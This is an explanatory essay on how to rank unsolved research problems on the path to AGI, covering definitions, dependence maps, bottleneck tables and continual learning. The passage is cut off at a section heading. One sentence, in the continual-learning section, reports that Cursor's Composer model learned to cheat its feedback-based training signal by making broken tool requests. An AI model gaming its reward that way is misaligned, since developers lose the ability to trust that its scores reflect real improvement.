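# Ranking the unsolved problems on the way to AGI, and judging progress before any is clearly solved

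## The question, and three meanings of priority

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people across the full range of cognitive tasks. Researchers often list subproblems, the research problems they think must be solved before AGI is possible. Many lists include planning, lasting memory and learning from few examples. A laboratory can use such a list to decide what to work on next, and a forecaster can use it to estimate how much work remains. Both are harder to do when people disagree about whether anyone has solved, or even started on, any of the subproblems.

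Two pieces from late 2025 disagree widely about how much research AGI still needs. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), published in October, reviewed the abilities in which GPT-5, then OpenAI's flagship language model, fell short of an educated adult. It concluded that AGI needed one breakthrough, in lasting memory, and otherwise ordinary research and engineering. Khoja gave even odds of AGI by the end of 2028. A month later, *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* (Bouchard, 2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, named six problems in basic research and said large language models had made no progress on any of them. In a later comment, Bouchard put the chance of AGI within a decade at much less than 0.01%.

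### Six problems and the claim of no progress

Bouchard's list begins with hierarchical planning, which means breaking a goal into smaller goals, and those into smaller ones still. Making a sandwich includes getting the bread, which includes walking to the kitchen, and the plan has to keep working if something along the way changes. Continual learning means learning after release. Developers stop training a language model before they release it, so if a user tells it on Monday how a firm wants its balance sheets laid out, its parameters will not have changed by Tuesday. Bouchard says learning from video is hard because video has no natural units. A text model predicts the next word, but a single pixel means nothing by itself. A system that tried to predict every pixel of a car approaching a red light would face too many possibilities, so it would do better to use the fact that cars stop at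 red lights.

Data efficiency concerns how much experience a system needs to learn something. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the strategy game StarCraft II, started from 971,000 recorded human games, about 18.5 years of non-stop play at ten minutes a game, and then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. Generalization is the ability to cope with what the training data did not cover. For example, an image classifier that learned bananas from 1,000 photographs may not recognize a cartoon banana. Reliability means being right so often that nobody has to check. A model that summarizes financial documents correctly nine times in ten saves little labour, since someone must still read everything to find the errors.

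A commenter immediately objected to the claim that language models have made no progress on any of this, pointing to OpenAI's o3 model. It had reached human level on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a couple of examples. That looks like some progress on generalization and data efficiency. The commenter later added that GPT-3, a much earlier model, would probably have failed the puzzles even with a trillion attempts at each, so something besides computing power had changed. Bouchard answered with an old analogy in which someone who climbs a tree is closer to the Moon than a friend on the ground, but no closer to getting there.

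Bouchard's answer is narrower than the original wording. Bouchard accepts that nearly any gain in AI is technically a gain in generalization or reliability, and denies only that such gains bring AI closer to general intelligence. "No progress" is then a judgement that current methods are the wrong route, trees rather than rockets. Test scores, whether high or low, cannot settle that judgement.

### What people mean by AGI

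The two probabilities describe different events. Bouchard means a system that thinks, plans, learns and solves problems as a human does, and as competently. Khoja means a score above 95% on the scale in *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which Khoja co-wrote. *A Definition of AGI* defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the breadth and depth of cognitive skill. It divides that skill into ten abilities, each worth ten points out of a hundred. The abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists based on a century of test results. The definition excludes physical skill. It also excludes economic value, because a narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions.

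OpenAI's charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, compared nine definitions, including this one, and saw an advantage in its ready measure of performance. They also saw two weaknesses. Some marks of intelligence, such as emotional understanding, have no clear price, and a capable system may earn nothing because law or custom keeps it out of use.

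Other definitions are based on learning. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a September 2026 analysis by ARC Prize, the organization that runs the ARC puzzles, describes AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues for such definitions because they come with their own measure, the speed of adaptation to new tasks. It also rejects the educated-adult standard, arguing that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way.

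The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen as a test, and the subproblems it raises depend on the definition of AGI. Under the educated-adult definition, dexterity is not a subproblem. Under the economic definition it arguably is, since cooking is paid work, although Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant to include robots, because the company had closed its robotics division in 2021. Under the learning definition, the question is how many failed meals the system needs before it cooks as well as a person with the same practice. Data efficiency therefore ranks first, and memorizing many recipes counts for little.

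Two groups can both start from human cognition and still end with different lists. Like Hendrycks and colleagues, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) list ten faculties in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind. Theirs include attention, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking). They leave out speed, which Hendrycks and colleagues count, because it depends partly on hardware. Researchers also disagree about whom to compare a system with. Burnell and colleagues would use a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, whereas Morris and colleagues ask for at least the median of adults who already have the skill in question. A system could beat the typical adult at tax law and still lose to the typical tax adviser. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, prefers the stricter comparison because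 employers fill most jobs with specialists.

Announcements of AGI settle little because so many standards are in use. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed the AGI era but called the term a "gray, fuzzy thing", according to The Hornet's *Special Edition*, a business newsletter. Marcus thought Astra might meet one or two of ten criteria he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*.

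### Subproblems, milestones and benchmarks

Criteria like those of Marcus and Brundage are milestones, observable achievements that people take to show that part of the path is complete. Unlike the solution of a subproblem, a milestone is something anyone can see a system has or hasn't reached. People disagree about whether reaching it shows that the underlying problem is solved. A benchmark is narrower than a milestone: a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule.

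The three meanings of priority give different answers for ARC-AGI-3. This benchmark puts a system into small turn-based games without instructions, so it must discover the rules and the goal by acting. Before the launch, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and guessed that AI systems, even once they could finish the games, would need many more actions than people. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in a set-up that let it carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9% in one that also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. In the second set-up, at its highest reasoning setting, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. By November, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had reached 100%, and the best models from Google and Anthropic were above 97%.

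The benchmark is therefore saturated, meaning that scores are too high to separate the leading systems. AI has also passed a milestone by matching humans in the number of actions needed to master an unfamiliar game. These results don't settle whether anyone has solved the subproblem of generalization. ARC Prize does not call Astra an AGI, since the games have fixed mechanics and closed goals, unlike most of life. Still, mastering such a game in few moves requires exploring, inferring rules and planning, so these results make a flat claim of "no progress" harder to defend than it was in November 2025.

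### Three meanings of priority

Suppose everyone accepted one list. Calling an item on it a priority could still mean three different things.

Priority could mean that a problem comes first in a dependence order, because researchers cannot solve some other problem without it. Bouchard hints at one such link, between AlphaStar's inability to learn StarCraft from scratch and the unsolved problem of hierarchical planning, but otherwise does not rank the six problems. A dependence order holds only until someone finds a way to solve the later problem without the earlier one.

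It could also mean that the item is the bottleneck, the component whose weakness currently limits the whole system most. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine whose weakest part limits its power. The bottleneck can change quickly, because once engineers fix the weakest part, another becomes the weakest.

Priority could also mean that an hour of research on the item produces more improvement than an hour spent anywhere else. That depends on the size of the gap, how much researchers already know about closing it, and how many of them are trying.

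A hypothetical example shows how the three meanings can produce different rankings. An AI clerk handles insurance claims. It has to understand the caller, see the damage in photographs, judge from them what caused it, and remember how the office settled earlier claims. A claim comes out right only if all four steps succeed, and failures at different steps are independent. The clerk's success rates are 80% for hearing, 90% for seeing, 70% for judging and 40% for memory, so it gets about 202 claims in a thousand right (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.4). Suppose 100 hours of research would raise hearing to 90%, seeing to 92% and memory to 42%, but would not improve judging until seeing improves.

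| Step | Success rate now | Claims right per 1,000 if this step were perfect | Claims right per 1,000 after 100 hours on this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing | 80% | 252 | 227 |
| Seeing | 90% | 224 | 206 |
| Judging | 70% | 288 | 202 |
| Memory | 40% | 504 | 212 |

Memory is the bottleneck by a wide margin, since perfect memory would more than double the output. But the next 100 hours are best spent on hearing, where they yield 25 more correct claims, compared with 10 for memory. Seeing is already the strongest of the four and improving it adds little directly, but it comes first in the dependence order because the 288 in the row for judging can't be reached until seeing improves. A manager, a critic of the product and an engineer drawing up a schedule could therefore each name a different priority and all be right.

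The example is tidier than any real system, but GPT-5 showed a similar split. It scored zero on long-term memory storage, which Hendrycks and colleagues call perhaps the most significant bottleneck. Khoja and Hiscott thought known techniques would overcome its weakness in audio if companies made the effort to apply them. Its failures on visual puzzles came at least partly from poor visual perception, since models did much worse when an engineer enlarged the puzzles without changing their logic. Anyone trying to improve the models' visual reasoning therefore had reason to start with perception.

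### What a forecast needs

Estimating the remaining effort requires a list of subproblems, a test for when each is complete, and a rate of progress. If a list has ten items and researchers complete two a year, the eight left after the first year will take four more years at a steady pace. Without the test, nobody can count how many items are completed each year.

The lists of unsolved problems differ less than the tone of the debate suggests. Khoja and Hiscott, like Bouchard, include continual learning. They also worry about hallucinations, a model's confident false statements, which are part of what Bouchard calls reliability. They found that models judging videos had a weak grasp of physics, a problem close to learning from video. There is more disagreement about how to test progress. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks for each ability so that anyone can grade a model against them.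 Bouchard distrusts early measurement, arguing that a poor proxy soon replaces what it was meant to measure, and would rather judge progress by reading the research.

Much of the disagreement over the rate of progress follows from that. On the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-4 (2023) scores 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scores 57%. Bouchard sees no progress over the same period on the problems that matter. More data about either model would not settle the dispute, because they disagree about what the data would have to show to count as progress.

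This problem affects the three kinds of priority unequally. Finding a bottleneck requires at least rough scores for every component. Comparing returns on effort also requires knowing how quickly each score improves with work. Establishing a dependence order requires less, because one can argue, without agreeing on how well any system does either, that a system must see a puzzle before it can reason about it.

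## Ranking by dependence: which problem must be solved first

Anyone who accepts several such claims can combine them into a map, with an arrow from each prerequisite to the problem that needs it. The map gives an order of research, in which researchers start with the problems that have no prerequisites and can begin any other problem once they have solved its prerequisites.

The idea that some problems must be solved before others has some support outside AI. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) mention the theory that a song-like forerunner of language made grammar possible. Their example from AI is the training of many-layered networks by small, repeated corrections, which arguably led to fast progress in image recognition, translation and speech recognition. But these three abilities improved because they shared a training method, and none of them had to come before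 the others.

### An order borrowed from child development

Children acquire abilities in a fairly regular sequence, so child development is an obvious place to look for an order. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) used it for a roadmap that grew out of a workshop at the University of Tennessee in October 2009. The twelve authors began without an agreed starting point or goal. They adopted the goal of Nils Nilsson, an early leader of the field, who wanted general-purpose systems that could learn any of the thousands of jobs people do. They based the steps towards it on human growth from birth to adulthood.

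They drew the landscape on two axes. One came from the psychologist Jean Piaget, who held that children first learn to perceive and move, then to picture things in their minds, then from about six to reason about classes and numbers, and from adolescence to reason about hypothetical events. The other came from Lev Vygotsky, who stressed the social side of development. He held that children think aloud before they think silently, can do with help what they cannot yet do alone, and adopt tools such as books and calculators from their culture.

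Adams and colleagues placed seven scenarios on this landscape, each a set of tasks in a particular environment. A system might learn video games its developers had never seen, attend a virtual or robotic preschool, work through a school reading curriculum, retell stories and films, or join a high-school class as an avatar. In the Wozniak test, named after Apple's co-founder, a robot enters an unfamiliar house and makes coffee to the householder's taste. The seventh scenario is Nilsson's goal itself.

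The authors agreed on little about the order. They positioned the scenarios by how much cognitive development each demands, but drew no routes between them. They also listed 14 areas of competence, including perception, memory and planning, and decided not to rank them. Researchers in deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) and in developmental robotics often assumed that perception and movement should come first, while researchers who built logic-based systems found it more natural to start with language and inference. Any ranking would have favoured one camp, and the authors wanted the camps to work together. Their decision was therefore partly diplomatic, and an order may still exist. But if established research programmes can pursue the same abilities in opposite orders, the right order is at least not obvious.

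The roadmap also let researchers work on later problems before solving earlier ones. In its high-school scenario, the system receives the classroom as ready-made symbols, and hidden staff may do the speech recognition. A finished AGI may need to see and hear before it can take part in a lesson, but researchers can study how it would learn algebra before anyone has solved vision. They therefore don't always have to solve problems in the order in which a finished system would need the solutions.

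Adams and colleagues had no order for solving the problems, so they suggested judging progress by coverage. Good results on tasks covering a quarter of the competence areas would be interesting, half would be very substantial progress, and 90% would mean that AGI was almost there. They also repeated a warning from John Laird and Robert Wray that a design which meets some of the requirements may not extend to the rest. Solving the right problem first does not help if the solution has to be thrown away later, which is also the problem with Bouchard's climber in the tree.

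More recent evidence suggests that machines do not acquire abilities in the order children do. In *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2024) wrote 1,503 questions about 12 abilities, arranged by Piaget's stages. Object permanence, the knowledge that a hidden thing still exists, is an early ability. In one test of it, someone hides a ball under one of several cups and shuffles them, and the model has to say where the ball is. Later abilities include working out how a mechanism behaves. People do well at every stage, but the 230 models tested, all of which handle images as well as text, did significantly better on the late abilities than on the early ones. A model's score on the advanced abilities also did not correlate with its score on the simple ones that supposedly support them.

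Li and colleagues conclude that the models lack real understanding and rely on shortcuts. When they altered images so that the right answer changed, they found that larger models still relied on shortcuts. Machines may instead acquire abilities in a different order from children. Poor visual perception may also explain part of the result, as it did for GPT-5 on visual puzzles. The missing correlation is harder to explain, because better models tend to be better at most things, which should have produced some correlation even if no ability depended on any other. These models date from before mid-2025, and later ones may have caught up on the cups and balls, but that would not change the order in which models acquired the abilities.

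### Asking experts for the prerequisites

Cremer and Whittlestone wanted early warnings of major advances in AI. They call these warnings canaries, after the birds that miners took underground to detect bad air. A canary is a milestone that opens the way to many others, so reaching it suggests that faster progress is coming.

Their method starts with choosing an event to watch for. The event can be narrow, such as software that manipulates elections, or broad, such as high-level machine intelligence. They define the latter as AI that performs like an average adult on the cognitive measures that economically relevant tasks require. They expect maps of narrow events to be more reliable.

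The organizers next choose experts from many disciplines and ask them where AI falls short, because nobody is trained to name the milestones to human-level AI. A machine-learning researcher knows where everyday methods fail, and a psychologist knows which human capacities machines seem to lack. The organizers turn each of these shortcomings into a milestone. The experts then draw the arrows between milestones, arguing over disagreements and voting if they have to. Finally, they pick out the milestones with many outgoing arrows and any that are the only route to something important.

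Cremer and Whittlestone already tried part of this in their 2020 workshop paper, *Canaries in Technology Mines*. They drew on interviews with 25 experts: nine in machine learning, five computer scientists specializing in AI, three philosophers, two cognitive psychologists, two mathematicians, and one each from animal cognition, neuroscience, neuro-informatics and engineering. One interview question was what deep learning would never be able to do.

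The answers produced a list of 34 milestones, ranging from grammar and answering questions about images, through common sense and causal reasoning, to conscious perception. Four of Bouchard's six problems appear under similar names, as hierarchical decomposition, continual learning, efficient learning and cross-domain generalization. One entry, interpretability, refers to people's ability to understand what happens inside a network, not to an ability of the machine. Several others overlap because Cremer and Whittlestone kept each expert's own wording.

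The list reflects the views of 25 experts, but Cremer and Whittlestone drew the arrows that order it themselves. They present the result as one of many possible maps, and cite an earlier survey in which experts found many different relationships between milestones plausible.

### Counting the arrows

They explain one part of the map arrow by arrow, starting with compact representation, which combines three entries from the list. A system with this ability can reduce what it observes to abstract parts and attach symbols to them for later use. Compact representation leads to flexible memory, the ability to store, retrieve and update knowledge, because raw observations are too bulky to store.

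Five other problems depend on flexible memory. To reinterpret old data in light of new information, a system must retrieve and alter what it stored. Learning from changing data and continual learning both require it to modify earlier data as new data comes in. In a brittle environment, where rewards are unclear or arrive long after the action that earned them, it has to remember what it did and what followed. Analogical reasoning compares representations, so the system must retrieve those of earlier observations.

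Seven abilities can be ranked in 5,040 orders. If every arrow marks a strict requirement, 120 of these remain, with representation first, memory second and the other five in any order. A laboratory that accepted the arrows would know to work on representation and then memory, but it would need some other reason to choose between continual learning and analogical reasoning after that.

Choosing which milestone to watch also requires a measure of importance. Cremer and Whittlestone count outgoing arrows, and in this part of the map flexible memory has five and representation has one. If we instead count every milestone that depends on each, directly or indirectly, representation has six and memory has five, because representation leads to memory and to everything that memory leads to. On the full map, representation also leads to grammar, mathematical reasoning and concept formation, so they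 named both representation and flexible memory as canaries.

Both ways of counting treat every arrow as certain. Suppose each arrow has the same chance *p* of being right, independently of the others. Memory then unlocks 5*p* abilities on average. Representation unlocks memory with probability *p* and each of the remaining five abilities with probability *p*², because two arrows must be right, for an average of *p* + 5*p*². The two averages are equal when *p* is 0.8.

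| Counting rule | Compact representation | Flexible memory |
|---|---|---|
| Direct successors | 1 | 5 |
| All descendants | 6 | 5 |
| Expected descendants, each arrow 90% likely | 4.95 | 4.50 |
| Expected descendants, each arrow 70% likely | 3.15 | 3.50 |

Representation therefore ranks ahead only for someone more than 80% confident in each arrow. Cremer and Whittlestone call the arrows initial hypotheses for a wider range of experts to check, which suggests they are less confident than that. The more doubtful the arrows, the more the count favours abilities with many direct successors over those at the start of a long chain.

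The totals also depend on how finely people divide the list. Learning from changing data and continual learning have almost the same definition, and a single sentence justifies both arrows. Merging them would cut memory's direct successors to four and representation's descendants to five, but wouldn't change the ranking. On a map with 34 overlapping entries, though, a milestone can seem more important merely because someone split one of its successors in two. The choice of canaries can change too. In 2021 Cremer and Whittlestone added a third canary from the same interviews, the ability to use concepts that aren't visible in a scene, such as number or intention.

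### What had arrived by late 2026

AI products clearly have several of the 34 abilities already. They routinely write grammatical prose, answer questions about long texts and describe images. They also find mathematical proofs, which is much of what mathematical reasoning means in the list. But continual learning was still an open research problem in late 2026.

This is a problem for the arrow from flexible memory to analogical reasoning. The list defines analogical reasoning as the ability to detect abstract similarities, which is close to what the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles test. OpenAI's o3 reached human level on those puzzles, yet GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, scored zero on storing long-term memories. If flexible memory means lasting memory, models achieved analogical reasoning before the memory it supposedly requires.

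Brittle environments are a less clear case. The ARC-AGI-3 games that GPT-6 Astra mastered are less irregular than the environments the experts had in mind, but they require a player to explore without knowing the goal, which is a large part of the difficulty.

A defender of the map can reply that the prerequisite was present in another form. A language model can consult everything in its prompt, including the examples in a puzzle, so it can compare earlier observations without storing them permanently. In ARC-AGI-3, Astra relied on its own notes, and did far better when it also kept its hidden reasoning from earlier moves. Cremer and Whittlestone had proposed studying whether better memory improves performance in brittle environments, and here it apparently did.

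Counting a prompt and some notes as flexible memory explains the arrival of analogical reasoning but not the delay in continual learning. If flexible memory has already arrived, the obstacle to continual learning on the map is gone, yet models with long prompts and good notes still did not learn lastingly from experience. A stricter definition of memory explains that delay, but it means analogical reasoning arrived too early for the map's order. Someone who switches between the two definitions can reconcile the map with any outcome.

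### Symbols that nobody built

The same defence works better for compact representation. Researchers have long argued that abstract reasoning needs symbols, stand-ins that can represent anything, as *x* does in algebra. Adams and colleagues adopted a set of requirements for AGI that includes a symbol system. Nobody built one into the large language models, which learn to predict text, so when they succeeded at reasoning, they seemed to have gained an ability without its prerequisite.

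*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports something very like symbols inside the language model Llama3-70B. The model's early layers turn words into abstract variables according to how the words relate to one another. The middle layers predict the next variable in the pattern, and later layers turn that variable back into a word. The prerequisite had been met after all, but researchers discovered this only after the model could already reason.

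In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) tested the dependency by experiment. They trained small networks to complete three-part patterns. After seeing "dog cat cat", a network given "sun pen" should answer "pen"; after "dog cat dog", it should answer "sun". To find out whether a network used symbols, they changed its internal representation of the example's last word to stand for the opposite pattern, then counted how often the answer flipped. A high flip rate means the network relies on an abstract symbol rather than particular words.

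Networks trained with a vocabulary of 500 words or more had flip rates close to 100%. With 100 words and only two patterns, networks still solved new problems with over 95% accuracy, but their flip rate was 5%. They had found a solution based on simple word statistics. When Li and Webb kept training them long after they had mastered the task, the flip rate rose sharply, so the networks had gained the ability before its supposed prerequisite.

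The symbols can still be useful despite those results. Li and Webb also trained networks on data in which each word always played the same role, then reversed the roles in the test. Networks with the small vocabulary failed, while those with a larger one coped. The networks did not need symbols for problems like those in training, but probably needed them for the reversed ones. Whether abstraction requires symbols therefore depends on the test used to define abstraction.

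Li and Webb found that varied training data led networks to develop symbols. The type of network mattered little, and even a much simpler design than the one behind language models developed them. This weakens the case for using a map of abilities as a research plan. Symbols may be a prerequisite for robust abstraction, but a laboratory that wanted them would have done better to vary its data than to start a project on symbols. The experiment used small networks and three-word patterns, so it provides no direct evidence about memory or continual learning.

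### What could prove the map wrong

Whether a counterexample matters depends on what an arrow between two milestones means. In their 2020 paper, Cremer and Whittlestone use it to mean that progress on the first milestone makes progress on the second more likely. A year later they also allow a stronger reading, in which the second is impossible without the first. Imagine that researchers test 40 systems for flexible memory and for success in brittle environments. Twelve of the 20 systems that pass the memory test also cope with the environments, as do three of the 20 that fail it. Those three refute the claim that flexible memory is necessary. The weaker claim is still consistent with the results, since the success rate is 60% among systems that pass the memory test and 15% among those that fail it.

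Even the weaker claim would need more support than that, because newer systems tend to be better at both tasks whether or not one depends on the other. A more informative test is to change the prerequisite in a single system and measure the effect on the other ability. The two set-ups for Astra in ARC-AGI-3 come close to this, although neither removed memory completely. The method works best if abilities are fairly separate. Under cognitive synergy, the hypothesis that the parts of a mind achieve little until many of them work together, removing any one part might damage all the rest.

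Each milestone also needs its own test. Otherwise people can argue that any model that reasons by analogy must have flexible memory, and no result could count against the claim that such reasoning depends on it. The test for flexible memory has to state in advance whether notes or a long prompt qualify.

Cremer and Whittlestone accept that they can learn how accurate their method is only by using it and tracking its predictions. They also suggest a low threshold for naming canaries, since a false alarm does less harm than a missed warning. A low threshold makes sense for a regulator deciding what to monitor, but it makes the method's failures harder to notice, because nearly any advance will follow some canary.

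The claim that continual learning depends on memory could be tested as a prediction that no system will improve at a job over a month of doing it unless it can also recall a fact a week after seeing it once, without rereading anything. A system that failed the recall test but improved for a month by consulting its own notes would refute this.

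## Ranking by bottleneck and by return on effort: continual learning

A laboratory can also rank subproblems without knowing which depend on which. To find the bottleneck, as with the insurance clerk, it works out which component would add most to the output if it were perfect. To rank by return on effort, it multiplies each of these gains by the chance that research will achieve it, then divides by the work required.

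The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel employs video editors, who spend months learning what he and his audience like. An AI that replaced them would have to operate the editing software, understand the footage and remember the client's taste, and an edit would be good only if all three went right. With the invented success rates below, 168 edits in a thousand would be good (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.3).

| Component | Success rate now | Extra good edits per 1,000 if perfect | Chance that research succeeds | Researcher-years needed | Expected extra edits per researcher-year |
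|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating the software | 70% | 72 | 80% | 4 | 14.4 |
| Understanding the footage | 80% | 42 | 50% | 3 | 7.0 |
| Remembering the client's taste | 30% | 392 | 10% | 10 | 3.9 |

Memory is the clear bottleneck, but it is also the worst use of the next researcher-year. Its low return depends mostly on the estimated 10% chance of solving it. At any chance above 37%, memory would rank first by both methods. Each success also changes the figures in the table. Once the software skills are perfect, for example, perfect memory would add 560 good edits instead of 392, because fewer edits would fail for other reasons.

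### The case for putting it first

Patel thinks the inability to learn on the job holds back AI in general. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he recalls a dinner at which a biologist described deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to classify such images. Patel took the example as support for his own view, because each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and building a training process for every such small task would not be worthwhile, while a person can learn the task at work.

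Patel also notes that AI companies pay for practice environments in which models learn to use a browser or build financial models in Excel. He argues that this would be pointless if models were about to learn such things for themselves. This evidence is weaker, because he accepts that it makes sense to teach common tools once for all users.

Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, from January 2026, collected other views. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" during 2026. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI thought larger systems would develop something indistinguishable from human learning, so nobody needed to solve the problem separately.

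### What people mean by continual learning

Some of this disagreement comes from how the term is defined. Under the strictest definition, a system has no separate training phase and keeps learning from whatever it encounters, as people do. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on the subject, told Transformer that such a system would have to gather its own training data, work out what problem it faced, and absorb new information without overwriting old memories. Current systems rely on engineers for most of this, a complaint Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik made in a March 2026 paper described in The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own*.

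A second definition requires only lasting changes to a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The field traditionally focused on such changes, and its main obstacle was catastrophic forgetting, in which training a network on a new task ruins its performance on earlier ones. A third definition covers any useful memory across sessions, wherever the system keeps it. The 2026 survey *Continual Learning in Transition* describes a shift in this direction, from changing weights to adapting the whole system, including its notes and stored skills. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* uses a still broader definition, with adaptation within a model's context as the first of three levels.

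Products released in 2026 meet only some of these definitions. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, collects billions of tokens (fragments of words) from users' sessions, turns users' reactions into a training signal and updates all the weights of its model, Composer. It checks the new version for lost abilities before releasing it. The whole cycle takes about five hours. According to a summary by daily.dev, users kept 2.28% more of the model's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. The model also learned to avoid bad scores by cheating, for example by making broken requests to its tools.

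Use makes lasting changes to Composer's weights, which satisfies the second definition. But engineers run the process to improve one model for everybody. A user who explains a firm's balance-sheet layout on Monday has no reason to expect Composer to know it on Tuesday. *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* argues that regularly retraining a model on records of its use is not continual learning.

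Anthropic chose the third kind. Its *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* (April 2026) introduced memories that an agent writes to files and its developers can inspect or export. A later feature, called dreaming, reads the existing memory and up to 100 past sessions, removes duplicates and outdated entries, and writes a new, better organized memory, according to The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn*. An agent with this kind of memory could handle the balance sheet by Tuesday, although its weights would not have changed.

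### Khoja's three grades of difficulty

A laboratory that ranks problems by return on effort needs to know how hard each one is. Khoja proposed three grades of difficulty. Business-as-usual research and engineering makes steady gains with known methods. A standard breakthrough is an advance on the scale of OpenAI's first reasoning models in 2024. A paradigm shift reshapes the whole field, like the arrival of pretrained transformers, the design behind today's language models. Khoja and Hiscott graded the gaps they saw in October 2025 as follows.

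| Gap | Evidence in 2025 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Visual reasoning | Score on a spatial test rose from 43.8% to 70.8% in 15 months; people average 88.9% | Business as usual |
| Intuitive physics | Best models barely beat chance at spotting impossible videos | Business as usual |
| Spatial memory | Score rose from 38.8% to 59.7% between GPT-4o and GPT-5 | Business as usual |
| Hearing and speech | A startup's voice models outperformed those of the largest companies | Business as usual |
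| Hallucinations | GPT-5 gave false answers to over 30% of hard factual questions; Claude models gave far fewer | Business as usual |
| Continual learning | No measurable ability in GPT-4 or GPT-5 | Standard breakthrough |

The evidence is stronger for some of these grades than for others. Scores were rising on visual reasoning and spatial memory. On speech and hallucinations, another company had already done better, so a solution was at least partly known. For intuitive physics, Khoja and Hiscott had neither rising scores nor a better competitor to point to, and relied on the fact that general progress tends to improve many abilities at once.

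They based their grade for continual learning mainly on the industry's attention and confidence. They argued that only a dedicated memory would work over weeks or months, which ruled out the lowest grade. But the large companies were investing in the problem, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said that ideas very close to existing ones might solve it, so a paradigm shift seemed unnecessary. They still called this gap the most uncertain.

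Christian Henning argues in *Continual Learning* (2025) that if AGI requires continual learning and nobody knows how to achieve it, any confident date for AGI is an illusion. Forecasters normally extend a past trend. On the spatial test in the table, models gained 27 points in 15 months and had 18 to go, so at the same pace they would match people in about ten more months. For continual learning, the only two scores were both zero, so the same method would predict that models never improve.

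His argument also affects the ranking by return on effort. Suppose a laboratory can say only that its chance of solving the editor's memory problem is between 1% and 60%. The return is then between 0.4 and 23.5 edits per researcher-year, so memory could rank last or first. Memory is still the bottleneck, because finding the bottleneck doesn't require an estimate of difficulty.

However, a score of zero does not prove that nothing is improving, because a test that every model fails cannot register small gains. Researchers have since built tests on which models get partial scores, but they rarely use the same one. In a 2026 talk published by Snorkel AI, a benchmark developer bet that any three recent papers claiming continual learning would nearly always evaluate it in completely different ways. Henning is still largely right about forecasting, because there will be no trend to extrapolate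 until many researchers run the same test on successive models. His conclusion about AGI also depends on continual learning being necessary for it, which is much less certain.

### Workarounds

A workaround uses one strong ability to cover for a missing one. Hendrycks and colleagues call workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they create a brittle illusion of general ability. Three workarounds stand in for continual learning. A long context lets a model reread everything relevant before it answers. Retrieval searches an outside store and adds the passages it finds to the prompt. Written memory lets the model keep notes for later sessions.

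Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that training on very broad data and learning within a long context might together be enough for AI systems he compares to a "country of geniuses in a data center". He said a person would need days or weeks to read a million tokens. He gave the example of coding agents, which read a company's code into their context. A new engineer may need six months to understand that code, he said, but few users complain that the agents lack experience at the firm.

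Patel replied that programming is unusual because the code itself is an external memory. Amodei took this as support, since it meant that reading could replace months of learning. Both points hold if the workaround succeeds in jobs that leave a good written record. Patel's video editors are a harder case. Amodei expects an AI to study past edits and audience comments and to question the staff, which amounts to assembling a record. In Patel's experience, models did about a seven-out-of-ten job of picking clips from a transcript, and he couldn't help them improve as he could a human employee.

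They also disagreed about context length. Patel observed that context windows had grown from about 2,000 tokens in 2020 to 128,000 in 2023 but much less since, and that users reported worse answers when they filled very long windows. Amodei called longer windows an engineering problem that requires training on long texts and finding enough memory on the chips. An agent that gathers 30,000 tokens of useful experience a day would fill a million-token window in 33 days and need 5.4 million tokens for six months.

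When the context window fills up, many agents summarize it and continue from the summary. In *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026), a model retained 36.8% of the knowledge after three rounds of summarizing, compared with 80.4% when the researchers trained the knowledge into the weights instead. If each round loses the same share, ten rounds would leave about 4% in the summaries and 48% in the weights. Summaries would then postpone the problem for a few rounds at most, although an agent that also kept its original records could still look things up.

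One advantage of written memory over weights is that another model can read it. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), agents handled simulated banking requests and stored short lessons from the feedback. Two different models then swapped their stores and worked on tasks that neither could solve alone. The lessons also helped the model that received them. A firm that replaces its model can therefore keep what its agents have learned, which would be harder if that knowledge were in the old model's weights.

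### How much the workarounds teach

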